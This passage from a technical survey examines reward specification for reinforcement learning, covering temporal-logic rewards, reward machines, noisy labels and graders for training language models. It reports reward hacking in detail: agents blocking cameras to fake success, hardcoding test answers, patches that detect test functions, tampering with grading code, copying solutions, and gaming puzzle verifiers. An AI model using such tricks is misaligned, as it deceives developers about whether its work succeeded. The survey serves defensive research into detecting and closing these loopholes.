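Their guarantee applies to average reward, but most training maximises a discounted return, so they solve a series of discounted problems with γ = 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The resulting policies are optimal once k is large enough, but there is no general way to tell how large that is. Alur and colleagues had already proved that no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for safety formulas after a number of samples fixed in advance. For example, suppose one of two actions has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the safe state each time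 it is taken. Ten thousand trials of that action have only a 1% chance of revealing the danger, yet an agent that always chooses it will eventually fail.

### Discounting the formula

Another way to make rewards and formulas agree is to change what the formulas mean. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a logic in which a formula has a value between 0 and 1. If p first becomes true after n steps, "eventually p" has the value λⁿ, where λ is a discount factor below 1. If p first fails after n steps, "always p" has the value 1 − λⁿ. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the value from 1.

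If every operator in a formula uses the same discount factor λ, an algorithm can build a reward machine whose discounted return equals the formula's value on every run. For "always p", the machine gives a reward of 1 − λ per step until p fails and zero afterwards, so if p holds for n steps before failing, the return is 1 − λⁿ. Learning with a fixed number of samples also becomes possible, because events in the distant future hardly matter. If a formula mixes different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory, so in general no finite reward machine can match the formula.

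The agreement is exact, but the designer no longer gets the original property. With λ = 0.99, the risky shortcut is still the best way to "eventually reach the goal". A policy that stays safe for 500 steps and then crashes for certain has a value of 0.993, which is higher than the 0.99 for a policy that crashes immediately one time in a hundred and otherwise never crashes. Contradictions can also have a positive value. No run satisfies both "always p" and "eventually not p" in ordinary LTL, but in the discounted logic an agent that keeps p true for 69 steps and then makes it false scores about 0.5.

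### Putting the formula first

*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) keeps the formula's ordinary meaning and adds a discounted reward as a secondary goal. Its machine has both rewards and accepting transitions. The best policy first maximises the probability of passing through accepting transitions infinitely often, and only then the discounted reward.

They illustrate the need for this with a robot that patrols four corner rooms. A loose electrical wire blocks the corridor between two of them. The robot can take a long detour on every round, or it can try to fix the wire, which puts it out of action with probability 1/5 but allows shorter rounds if it succeeds. Suppose each corridor takes ten steps, so a round takes 60 steps with the detour and 40 without, and each round earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, the detour has a return of about 1.22 and trying to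 fix the wire has a return of about 1.63. Increasing γ doesn't help, because trying to fix the wire also has the higher long-run average reward, at 0.8/40 = 0.02 per step compared with 1/60, about 0.017. But the robot keeps patrolling forever with probability 1 if it takes the detour and only 0.8 if it tries to fix the wire, so putting the formula first makes the detour the best policy.

Hahn and colleagues used an ordinary learning algorithm on nine small examples with up to 1,254 states, and the learned values matched those they calculated directly. The method turns the two goals into one by giving the formula a very large weight. The weight required depends on the environment.

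They also suggest this approach for the CoastRunners boat, where the formula would require finishing the race and the reward would be the game score. That would stop the boat from circling forever, but it could still circle for an hour and then finish. Hahn's team proves that a best policy may not exist in such cases. If an agent earns 1 for action a and 0 for action b, and must choose b infinitely often, it can always earn slightly more by delaying b longer. The boat, like the circling agent in the grid world, needs a formula with a deadline.

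### Rewards for partial success

A reward that arrives only when a formula becomes true gives an agent little guidance, so several methods measure how close the agent is to satisfying or violating the formula. Qian and Mitsch (2023), in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to speed limits. They started with a verified hybrid-system model of a train protection system, which comb有ines discrete decisions with continuous motion. They derived an arithmetic formula from the model that tests whether the controller's next action is safe. They then used the amount by which an action violates this formula as a penalty, added to a handwritten reward for driving fast and smoothly.

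In one configuration, training converged after 1,250 epochs, compared with 3,000 for a fully handwritten reward, but the two used different learning rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Some of the trained agents broke the speed limit where the next limit was lower than the current one. The proof applies to the model and doesn't prevent a trained policy from accepting a penalty in exchange for faster progress. One example function cubes the penalty to make it stronger, but this reduces a penalty of 0.5 to 0.125. A later version uses the cube root for small speed violations instead.

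In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli generate the reward from a temporal formula over finite sequences. Each proposition has a value between 0 and 1. For example, if a pole may tilt by at most 12 degrees, "balanced" has the value 0.5 when it tilts by 6. "Eventually" takes the highest value so far and "always" takes the lowest, so after one tilt of 6 degrees, "always balanced" can never rise above 0.5 again. A monitor stores these values in registers and, after every step, rewards the agent with the formula's current value times a weight. If the agent violates a safety formula, the monitor can withhold all further rewards. The number of states and transitions in the monitor grows only linearly with the length of the formula.

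In 12 environments, they compared these graded rewards with true-or-false rewards and with each environment's handwritten reward. They measured performance with a task-completion score that the agent never saw, and averaged it over training. The table shows five of the environments.

| Environment | Handwritten | True or false | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part pendulum) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
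| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| Frozen Lake (a grid world) | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

Graded rewards beat true-or-false rewards in all of the 12 environments except Frozen Lake, but the handwritten reward scored highest in nine of the 12. Adalat and Belardinelli note that straight-line distance can mislead an agent in a grid world because it ignores obstacles, and that some handwritten rewards use information the formulas left out.

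They prove that the monitor holds the correct value of the formula after each step. But the policy with the highest return may not end with the highest value, because the monitor gives a reward after every step. Suppose the formula is "eventually reach the goal" and the episode ends at the goal. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays halfway forever, where the value is 0.5, gets a return of 50, while stepping onto the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A compiled reward can therefore contain the same kind of loophole as a handwritten one, and a search for cycles that yield reward would find it.

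### What rewards and formulas can each express

Some of these mismatches are unavoidable, because rewards and formulas can rank policies differently. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective. They count one as able to express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. This test is stricter than requiring agreement on the best policies. They consider only policies that choose actions based on the current state alone.

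A tiny change in a policy can make its probability of satisfying an LTL formula jump, but it changes a discounted return only slightly. Suppose the formula is "the agent never leaves the safe room" and a policy leaves with probability ε at each step. If ε is 0, the policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. If ε is even slightly above 0, the agent eventually leaves and the probability is 0. The formula therefore ranks all policies with ε above 0 equally, and below the policy with ε = 0. No discounted reward can reproduce this ranking, because if all the policies with ε above 0 had the same return, the policy with ε = 0 would have it too. Reward machines have the same limitation.

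Rewards, on the other hand, can express degrees of success. If three routes to a goal in a deterministic environment take 5, 10 and 15 steps, a discounted reward can rank all three. A formula is either true or false for each route, so at least two must tie. A designer who wants the agent to arrive both safely and quickly may therefore need both a formula and a reward.

### What this means for checking reward code

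A checker might prove that a reward program gives a reward of 1 exactly once, at the moment F g becomes true. The reward in the pit example passes this check for every γ. But with γ = 0.99, its best policy fails one time in ten, even though another policy would never fail. So proving that a program and a formula agree on every labelled trajectory doesn't prove that they have the same best policies.

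A model checker can test this if it has a full model of the environment. It computes the highest probability with which any policy satisfies the formula, then the lowest such probability among policies that are optimal under the reward. In the example, these are 1 and 0.9. The same test is worth running on rewards compiled from formulas, unless the compiler guarantees that policies optimal for the reward are also optimal for the formula under the objective and discount factor used in training.

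Without a full model, knowing that one reliable policy exists still gives a weaker guarantee. If some policy always reaches the goal by step 20, the best return is at least γ¹⁹. A policy that fails with probability δ has a return of at most 1 − δ, so an optimal policy fails with probability at most 1 − γ¹⁹. This bound is 17% for γ = 0.99 and 1.9% for γ = 0.999, and reaches zero only when γ is 1.

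## Whether the automaton's symbols match the world

A proof about a reward program is a proof about propositions, whether the designer checks an existing program or compiles one from a formula. It applies to the world only if the labelling function correctly identifies when those propositions are true. *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this function as an agent's only access to the high-level state of its environment.

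Suppose a robot arm has to close a drawer. The reward machine gives a reward of 1 when c ("the drawer is closed") becomes true, and the episode then ends. A model checker confirms that the reward comes at most once and only when c is true. The code for c examines a camera image and returns true if it finds no gap at the front of the cabinet. Pushing the drawer shut takes 40 steps. Moving the arm in front of the camera takes 5 steps and also hides the gap. With γ = 0.99, closing the drawer has a return of 0.99³⁹, or about 0.68, and blocking the camera returns 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. The best policy therefore blocks the camera, although the reward machine contains no mistake and the proofs about it still hold.

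To find this loophole, a checker needs two propositions, one for whether the drawer is closed and one for whether the code reports that it is. The intended property refers to the first, and the reward machine reads the second. The modeller must also specify when the two can differ. If they can differ in any state, the best policy in the model may be to do nothing and wait for a false label, and almost every reward program will fail the check. If they can differ only when the arm covers the camera, the checker finds the real loophole, but only because someone had already identified that possibility and put it in the model.

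### Good guesses, wrong conclusions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, studied agents with correct reward machines and uncertain labels. In one grid world, the agent has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot. It can't tell whether a dig produced gold and has only an estimated probability that each square contains it. One method treats every dig as an independent chance, although either every dig in a square yields gold or none does. If the estimate for a worthless square is 30%, five digs there raise the supposed probability of having gold to 83%. Agents using this method usually kept digging in the same square.

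Even the best possible estimates can mislead an agent. In another example, a household robot can't see into the kitchen, and each chore has a one-in-three chance of needing no work. After the robot has spent ten steps outside the kitchen, the same method puts the probability that the dishes are done at 98%, when it is still one in three.

Rounding each estimate to "true" or "false" causes a different problem. Li's team describes a car that can't see the traffic light when reversing through an intersection. If the light is usually green, the rounded label is always "not red", so the car has an incentive to reverse through and ignore the light.

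### Labels from a vision model

In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) measured errors in the reward machines separately from errors in the labels. They used Gemma-4-31B, a model that accepts text and images, to write the machines and label the images. The 12 tasks took place in three simulated environments: a grid world with coloured shapes, a room with balls and boxes, and a robot arm facing a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube.

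Gemma first wrote the propositions for each environment and then a machine for each task, with ten runs per task. In 114 of the 120 runs, the machine was trace-equivalent to one written by an expert, meaning here that both count the same minimal sequences of labels, up to 15 steps long, as completing the task. The other six were malformed, for example because two transitions could apply at once. When Gemma received the expert's propositions, all 120 machines were equivalent. This success depended on Gemma writing a small machine for each independent subtask and a program then combining them. When Gemma had to write one machine for the whole task, it succeeded in 87 runs, and never on three of the four robot-arm tasks.

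This comparison doesn't cover the size of the rewards. The prompt calls for a reward of −1 whenever a machine leaves its accepting state, which cancels the 1 for reaching it. Without that penalty, a robot might earn reward repeatedly by opening and closing a drawer, and the machine would still count as equivalent. A search for cycles with positive reward would find the fault. Gemma also wrote the formulas that translated its propositions into the expert's, so the figure of 114 depends partly on those formulas.

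The table shows success rates on the robot-arm tasks, averaged over five training runs. Parac and Ardon used the expert's propositions and machines for training, so the success rates reflect the labels and the learning algorithm, not the generated machines. Gemma answered questions such as "Is the drawer open?" about recorded images, and a smaller network learned to reproduce its answers. "Belief" means that the agent kept a probability for each state of the machine instead of treating every label as correct.

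| Task | Labels trusted | Belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both and lock them | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Gemma's labels were 99% accurate for "the cube is in the drawer" but only 75% for "the drawer is open" and 59% for "the window is fully open", which is lower than the 64% it would have scored by always answering "no" about the window. The second task is the only one that requires the agent to recognise a closed drawer and a closed window, and the only one where the belief did much worse than true labels.

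Another learning algorithm reached 0.92 on that task with the same labels, so the 0.53 is partly due to the learning algorithm, though the other one did worse on both cube tasks. The success rates also don't show whether any policy had found a loophole. Both algorithms learned from a fixed set of recordings, so they couldn't try new ways of producing false labels. Parac and Ardon trained agents through live interaction only in the grid world, where Gemma's labels were 99.6% accurate. They did not test live training with poor labels, where loopholes are most likely.

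In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) trained agents live on learned signals, in a simulation of a robot with drawers and boxes. When a neural network predicted the reward for the whole task, the resulting policy earned a high return according to that network but almost none according to the true labels. Their method instead learns a labelling function and, for each proposition, estimates of how close the agent is to making it true or false. A reward machine specifies how to combine these into a reward for the task. On a task that rewards holding up a red box, the method earned a true return of 1,538, compared with 0 for the network. With the learned labels but without the progress estimates, it also earned 0, because an agent acting at random almost never picks up a box. Learning about each proposition separately worked much better here than learning a whole reward,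 but Li's team still considers ambiguous propositions a reward-hacking risk.

### How a belief softens label errors

In the grid world, Parac and Ardon flipped each label with a probability of 2%. With five labels per step, at least one is wrong in about 10% of steps, and a wrong transition in a reward machine affects later steps. One task was to visit six objects in a fixed order of colours. When the agent trusted every label, the machine's state became wrong in 46% of episodes, and success fell from 0.98 to 0.55. When it used a belief instead, success was 0.79. On a task that required avoiding triangles, success at the same error rate was 0.70 when the agent trusted every label and 0.85 when it used a belief.

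*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li and Klassen, 2024) treats uncertain labels as partial observability, in which the agent can't observe everything that determines its reward. Parac and Ardon illustrate how an agent can use a belief to handle this, with a machine that gives its reward when the agent reaches a red object. Every object has a colour and a shape. The labelling function detects a true proposition 90% of the time and wrongly reports a false one 5% of the time. It might, for example, report "red" but no shape.

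1. The agent may be on an empty square, and "red" is a false alarm. Empty squares have a prior probability of 58/64, so this explanation has a weight of 58/64 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about 0.037.
2. The agent may be on a red circle or a red triangle, and the labelling function missed the shape. This has a weight of 2/64 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95³, or about 0.002.
3. Dividing by the total gives a probability of about 6% that the agent has reached a red object.

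The reward is the change in the expected total, so the agent receives about 0.06 instead of 1. If the labelling function reports "red" and "circle" together, the probability rises to 84%. Much of the benefit comes from knowing that colours and shapes occur together. An agent using a simpler belief without this knowledge never succeeded on the six-object task with 2% errors.

The method needs estimates of how often each label is wrong. With a 5% error rate on the six-object task, an estimate of half the true rate did no harm, but an estimate of twice the true rate reduced success from 0.52 to 0.

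The calculation also treats errors in successive images as independent. With the same error rates, each report of "closed" multiplies the odds that the drawer is closed by 0.9/0.05 = 18, so three in a row multiply them by 5,832. But if the arm is blocking the camera, all three reports come from the same mistake, and the agent can prolong it by keeping still. A belief therefore helps much less with errors that a policy can cause than with random ones.

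Noise also affects attempts to learn a reward machine from experience. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac and Nodari, 2026) describes a method that learns machines from noisy labels by giving more weight to histories with less uncertainty. Agents using the learned machines performed about as well as agents with handwritten ones.

### What a check can establish about a labelling function

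How much a designer can prove depends on what the labelling function reads.

| The function reads | Example | What a check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| symbolic state | the agent is carrying an object of type "key" | the label is correct in every state of the model |
| sensor readings | the drawer is less than 1 cm from shut | the label is correct within a margin, if the sensor error has a known limit |
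| images, through a neural network | the drawer looks closed | how often the label was wrong on a test set |

In ARM-FM, a language model generates both reward machines and labelling functions, which it writes as code over symbolic state. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tell the model which attributes of the environment it may use, such as the agent's position and the object the agent is carrying. For a small grid world, a program can run each labelling function in every state and compare the result with a human-approved definition. This would catch code that misreads the environment's interface.

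One of the printed functions, `entered_goal_room`, returns true if the agent's horizontal position is below 5. This test is correct only if the goal room occupies those columns, which a program could check for every layout.

A proof that relies on sensor readings needs a margin for sensor error. If a position sensor is off by at most 0.3 cm and the code reports "closed" when the reading is below 1 cm, the real gap is always less than 1.3 cm when the code reports "closed". A designer who needs a gap below 1 cm has to lower the threshold to 0.7 cm. The best policy may use all of this margin, because the reward comes as soon as the label becomes true.

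Readings near a threshold can also make a label flicker. In the robot-arm machine printed in ARM-FM, coming near an object earns 0.2 and grasping it earns 0.4. Losing the grasp subtracts 0.4 and returns the machine to its initial state. Each cycle therefore earns a net 0.2, even though Creus Castanyer's team states that none of its machines has a cycle with positive total reward. An arm could collect this reward by repeatedly grasping and releasing the object. If the grasp label flickers and the code tests for nearness first, the arm could collect it while holding the object still.

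Moving from a simulator to a real robot often means moving from the first row of the table to the last. SafeManip, by Wan and colleagues, checks recorded robot simulations against temporal-logic safety properties. It reads the simulator's exact state and leaves the perception that real hardware would need to future work.

An error rate for learned perception applies only to the kind of data used to measure it. One system in the survey was eight percentage points less accurate on generated video than on recordings of the same tasks. The survey also reports that leading multimodal models made serious mistakes on tasks that people judge easily, such as calling a failed attempt to open a drawer a success.

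Good average accuracy is enough for ranking policies that were trained without the score. Training on the score is harder, as Wan's team explains, because the policy searches for inputs where the score is wrong, and it may need only one rare type of error to exploit. If a labelling function makes no mistakes on 3,000 independent test images, its error rate on similar images is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, but a policy can learn to produce images unlike any in the test set. The survey recommends measuring errors again on behaviour from the end of training, and rescoring that behaviour with verifiers the policy never trained against.

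Even an accurate label helps little if the rule that uses it is wrong. The survey discusses two systems in which a model writes such rules for robots. Code-as-Monitor generates programs that check for violated constraints, and ReKep expresses a task as relations between points on objects, which a solver turns into motion. Code-as-Monitor tests that its generated code runs, but neither system checks whether the generated constraints match what the task requires.

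### Errors in the environment model

The environment model, like the labels, can differ from the world. In the first example of model checking, an agent could collect a key bonus repeatedly by picking up the key and dropping it. Suppose the modeller leaves out the action "drop". The machine still has its faulty transition back to the initial state, but nothing in the model can trigger it. The checker then reports that the agent gets the bonus at most once and that the best return is at most 1.1. In the real environment, the agent can still get a return of about 5 by endlessly picking up and dropping the key. The checker will also miss any other loophole that uses "drop".

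Including the action with the wrong effect is no better than omitting it. If "drop" does nothing in the model, the transition probabilities for that action are off by 1, the largest possible error, whenever the agent has the key. Bounds that rely on small model errors are then useless.

Some methods for correcting labels also depend on an environment model. Parac and Ardon tell Gemma that the robot has to unlock the drawer before opening or closing it. The belief uses this rule to reject false reports that the drawer is open. If a worn lock let the drawer slide open, the belief would also reject correct reports that it was open.

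A designer can look for behaviour missing from the model by recording every transition during training and testing whether the model allows it. The first time the agent dropped the key, this test would fail, and the designer could add the action to the model and repeat the formal check. The test can't reveal an action the agent never tries, so it has to continue as long as the policy is learning or in use. It also compares labelled states, so if the camera is blocked and the code wrongly labels the drawer as closed, the test may still pass.

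## Test suites and graders used to train language models

Developers also use reward programs to train language models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward program, called a grader, checks the model's output, such as an answer to a mathematics problem or a change to software, and usually returns 1 if it accepts the output and 0 if it doesn't.

A loophole in such a grader is the set of outputs that the grader accepts but its developers did not want. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call each of these outputs a hack. All accepted outputs receive the same reward, so a model that produces only hacks gets the same maximum return as one that produces only correct outputs.

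Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the grader checks only that [7, 2, 5] gives 7 and [4] gives 4. A hack that returns the first number in the list passes both tests, but it gives the wrong answer whenever the first number isn't the largest.

### Why translation into an automaton mostly fails

The key-and-door reward could be translated into an automaton because it tests only a few facts about each step. A test suite runs whatever program the model has written, so a translation would have to cover every program the model could write. Rice's theorem rules this out in general. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends on what a program does rather than how its text looks, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. "Returns the largest number of any list" is one such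 property, so no grader that always finishes can accept exactly the correct functions. Limits on running time and input size make the question decidable in principle, but there are usually far too many inputs to try.

A grader that requires a machine-checked proof can avoid accepting wrong programs, but it also rejects correct programs submitted without a proof. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains models with this kind of reward.

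An ordinary test suite has a loophole if its list of inputs is fixed and the task allows others, because a program can store the expected answers in a table and return nonsense for everything else. Such a suite therefore can't be proved free of loopholes. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports real examples, including a query rewriter that was just a table of the 16 tested queries. Random inputs don't help if the generator always starts from the same seed. One patch in Rajan's audit recognised the test's seeds and looked up the answers in a table. In practice, how easily a model finds such a program matters more than whether one exists.

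The agent's environment also makes formal checking difficult. A coding agent works on a whole computer, with files, the project's version history and sometimes a network connection. One kilobyte of storage has about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible contents, too many to check one by one. The tests may also be stored on the same computer, where the agent can edit them.

Translation can still work for individual tasks. *SWE-Proof* (2026) provides formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. The benchmark's hidden tests missed around a quarter of the defects that verification against these specifications caught. But the method starts from a patch known to be correct. Agents that wrote their own specifications gained nothing from them, because those specifications left out some of the behaviour the bug reports required.

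Biyani and Dvijotham's SpecGuard looks for contradictions between a task's description and its tests. When the two contradict each other, every output that passes the tests is a hack. SpecGuard's success also depends on the kind of task. It proved a contradiction in 63% of runs when the disputed behaviour was a simple function of the input, but in only 18% when it involved a complicated algorithm. On 22 contradictions that arose naturally in public projects, it produced eight proofs. Of the 99 wrong verdicts Biyani and Dvijotham examined, 69% came from errors in matching the translated tests to the translated description, and none came from Lean's proof checking.

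### Parts that a checker can handle

Many graders contain small components that are much easier to analyse than the programs they grade. Answer parsers, for example, often use regular expressions, most of which convert directly into finite automata. The designer can write a second automaton for the intended format, such as a last line with "Final answer:" and the correct number. Subtracting this automaton from the parser's leaves exactly the texts that the parser accepts but the designer didn't want. A search then either finds such a text or proves that there are none. If the correct answer is 12 and the parser takes the first number in the text, the difference includes "12 is too small. Final answer: 15".

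*Before the Model Learns the Bug* tested a mathematics grader with a deliberately planted fault. The grader accepted 83% of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a final-answer marker reduced the rate to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly reduced it to zero. The study also tested existing tools, because planted faults don't show how common such mistakes are. The open-source grader math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the correct number in running text but not in the required format, so whether they count as hacks depends on how much the format matters. A stricter grader accepted none of the 60, but it failed to parse 24% of all the texts, compared with 10% for math-verify.

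SMT solvers are well suited to checking the arithmetic in a grader. Suppose a grader rejects a number if `abs(answer - truth) > 0.01`. If the designer asks for an accepted answer that is off by more than 10%, the solver can return an answer of 0 for a true value of 0.004. If it models Python's arithmetic exactly, it can also return NaN, the special value for "not a number". A greater-than comparison with NaN is always false, so this grader never rejects it.

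Rajan found a similar fault in a real grader for a scientific task, which gave full reward to tables whose key results had been replaced by NaN. Rajan corrupted correct outputs in known ways, such as scaling them or shuffling rows, and ran the grader on each. Five of 40 graders accepted at least one clearly wrong output. An AI agent had up to an hour per task to attack graders from the same collection and succeeded on none of the 61 tasks it finished. Corrupting correct outputs can therefore reveal errors that attacks miss.

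File permissions can also be checked exhaustively, because they are a finite set of rules about who may do what to which files. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check on similar rules that allow or block an AI agent's use of tools. The rules depend on ten features, such as the agent's role and the destination of the data, and a program computed the decision for all 124,416 possible combinations. Deleting one rule changed 10% of the decisions, and deleting another changed 2%. The same method could prove that a set of permissions never lets an agent write to the test files, provided the operating system enforces the permissions correctly.

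### Comparing programs by running them

When proof is impractical, a designer can compare a suspicious program's behavior with that of a program known to be correct. Rajan did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacker, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, saw the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct patch. It proposed up to three patches per task meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Another model then wrote 6 to 12 inputs per task for comparing each passing patch with the correct one. A task counted as hackable if any passing patch behaved differently from the correct one on at least one input.

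The table shows the share of the 49 tasks with at least one such patch. The figures for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Passes the tests | Also differs from the correct patch | Differs on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the correct patch | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the correct patch | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
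| Sonnet 5.5, not shown it | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The third column may overstate the problem, because a valid fix can differ from the official one in cases the bug report doesn't cover. The last column is stricter. The comparison is also necessary because, when Sonnet 5.5 had not seen the correct patch, 31% of its supposed hacks turned out to be the correct patch.

In R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks accepted a wrong patch. The count is uncertain because the run stored only excerpts of some patches, so Rajan could not rerun them.

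Rajan also examined 873 patches from the data used to train a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. All had passed their tests, but 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix on a case described in the bug report. A language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes and the other differences to be harmless or unclear. One patch removed security checks from a login system. No person checked these judgements, and a second model judged a somewhat higher share to be wrong.

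Adding tests to block hacks can make a grader penalise correct solutions. When language models wrote such tests, 65 of the 105 with a clear result (61.9%) failed on the correct patch. Some had trivial bugs such as a wrong import path, and one required the opposite of the documented behaviour. Keeping only tests that pass on the correct patch and fail on the hack avoids this problem. With this rule, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the same model's training data.

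Comparing two programs on a dozen inputs can show that they differ but can't prove that they are equivalent. The method also needs a correct program to compare with.

### Changing the task without changing the answer

Another substitute for proof relies on changes to a task that should not affect whether an answer is right. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models puzzles that describe the cars of several trains and state which trains go east. The model has to find a rule that explains this, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A simple grader checks only that the rule labels every train in the puzzle correctly, so it also accepts "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east", which lists the eastbound trains without explaining why they go east.

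Helff's team renamed all the trains and cars and graded the same answer again, because a real rule still works after the renaming but a list of names fails. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave no such lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Models that had not been trained with RLVR, such as GPT-4o, gave none. These models also differ in other ways, so the team trained two copies of the same model with different graders. The gap between the scores before and after renaming grew during training with the simple grader but stayed near zero with the grader that renamed the objects.

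This check shows only that an answer doesn't depend on names. The answers are short logical rules, so a parser could enforce much the same property by rejecting any rule that mentions a particular train or car. Both checks would still accept a rule that lists the eastbound trains by their features, such as "a train with a red car and two short blue cars, or a train with …".

### Grading in a separate environment

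Tampering requires a different defence. A grader can apply the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project, restore the original tests and run them in an environment the agent has never had access to. If the separation holds, the agent can't edit the tests or the recorded score. But the patch still runs alongside the tests, so it may be able to detect them. One patch in Rajan's audit inspected the list of running functions and behaved as requested only when it found the names of two test functions.

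A separate grading environment also doesn't stop an agent from copying an existing solution. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes training tasks from which the team had removed later changes to the project and unnecessary network access. Agents still retrieved material from an existing solution in 4% of attempts, and 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. In another 8%, agents tampered with the grading code, and 41% of those passed. Agents may tamper more often on difficult tasks, so these pass rates don't measure how much either behaviour helped.

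The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reports that OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A proof about a grader's logic would not have prevented the hack.

### Language models as judges

A model can judge whether outputs are acceptable without a formal specification or a correct solution. Its verdicts may be wrong, however, and several of these studies compared such verdicts with stronger evidence. In Rajan's repair experiments, a model judged whether each new test blocked the hack it targeted. Of the 61 positive verdicts that could be checked by running the test, 31 were correct. In one run, the model classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

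Biyani and Dvijotham used GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether tasks contradicted their tests, taking the majority of five answers. This method wrongly classified 40% of the contradictory tasks as consistent with their tests. SpecGuard, using the same model, made this error on 8% of them but gave no verdict on another 35%.

Judges seem to do better when their job is narrow. In one experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, a judge only had to identify which features an explanation mentioned, and a program calculated the score. A model trained with this judge did as well as models trained with an exact grader, though this was a single training run.

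Grading also depends on what the judge can observe. When the Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, judges given code and screenshots scored longer code higher, and the models learned to write more of it. A judge given recordings of the page in use, with buttons clicked and forms filled in, didn't have this effect.

### What accepted errors do to training

An available hack may still have little effect on the trained model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested this by training two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short Python tasks for 400 steps, repeated with five random seeds. One copy earned its reward from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from about a hundred extra tests per task.

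The original tests gave a reward 8.4 percentage points more often. But on new tasks, scored with the extra tests, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. The original tests had accepted 2,821 programs that the extra tests rejected. Zhang examined all of them and found that 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others had failed because of faults in the extra tests or in how those tests were run.

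The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and the share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow during training, either in this model or in 800-step runs of two other small models. One likely reason is that the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and does not favor a hack over a correct program if both earn 1. Zhang could also predict which tasks would have more errors by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and running both sets of tests. The resulting score correlated strongly (0.80) with each task's share of wrongly rewarded programs during training.

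Arunkumar's team found more harm in a setting where an exact grader could measure it at every step. A four-billion-parameter model had to name the features that explained why the tool-use rules had allowed or blocked a request. The exact grader calculated the true reasons from the 124,416 situations. In other runs, faulty graders supplied the reward and the exact grader scored the results. The true score before this training was 0.73. The table's middle column gives the chance that a grader prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as one half.

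| Grader used for training | Prefers the worse explanation | True score after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| exact | 0% | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| checks only the decision | 50% | 0.71 |
| checks that the features guarantee the decision | 21% | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| checks only that no responsible feature is missing | 13% | 0.69 |
| misreads each feature with probability 15% | 14% | 0.68 and 0.65 |
| can't tell similar features apart | 3% | 0.84 and 0.81 |

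The grader in the third row has a loophole that can be found without an experiment. Suppose a rule blocks any request that sends a password to an outside address. The password and the outside address together guarantee the decision, but so does the full list of ten features, so an answer that names every feature always passes. A check of this small grader could have proved this before training. The model learned to name nearly every feature. In one late example it named eight when three mattered, and the faulty grader's score rose to 0.94 while the true score fell.

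The effect was smaller in a second implementation. All ten runs with this grader lost between 0.02 and 0.10 in true score, compared with about 0.22 in the original setup. Tests of several possible causes didn't explain the difference. Arunkumar's team also describes graders for mathematics and code as exact, but Rajan's and Zhang's results contradict this.

Developers can't detect this kind of harm from the reward alone. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a case where every output the grader accepts is correct with one where some are hacks. The grader gives the same rewards in both cases, so the training record is the same, and no monitor that relies only on that record can tell them apart. The theorem doesn't cover monitors with independent information about correctness, such as a person who reads the programs or a second set of tests. Moya's team shows that using such information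 to check some of the accepted outputs can make it possible to reduce hacks without losing correct answers.

### Why fixed tests lose ground

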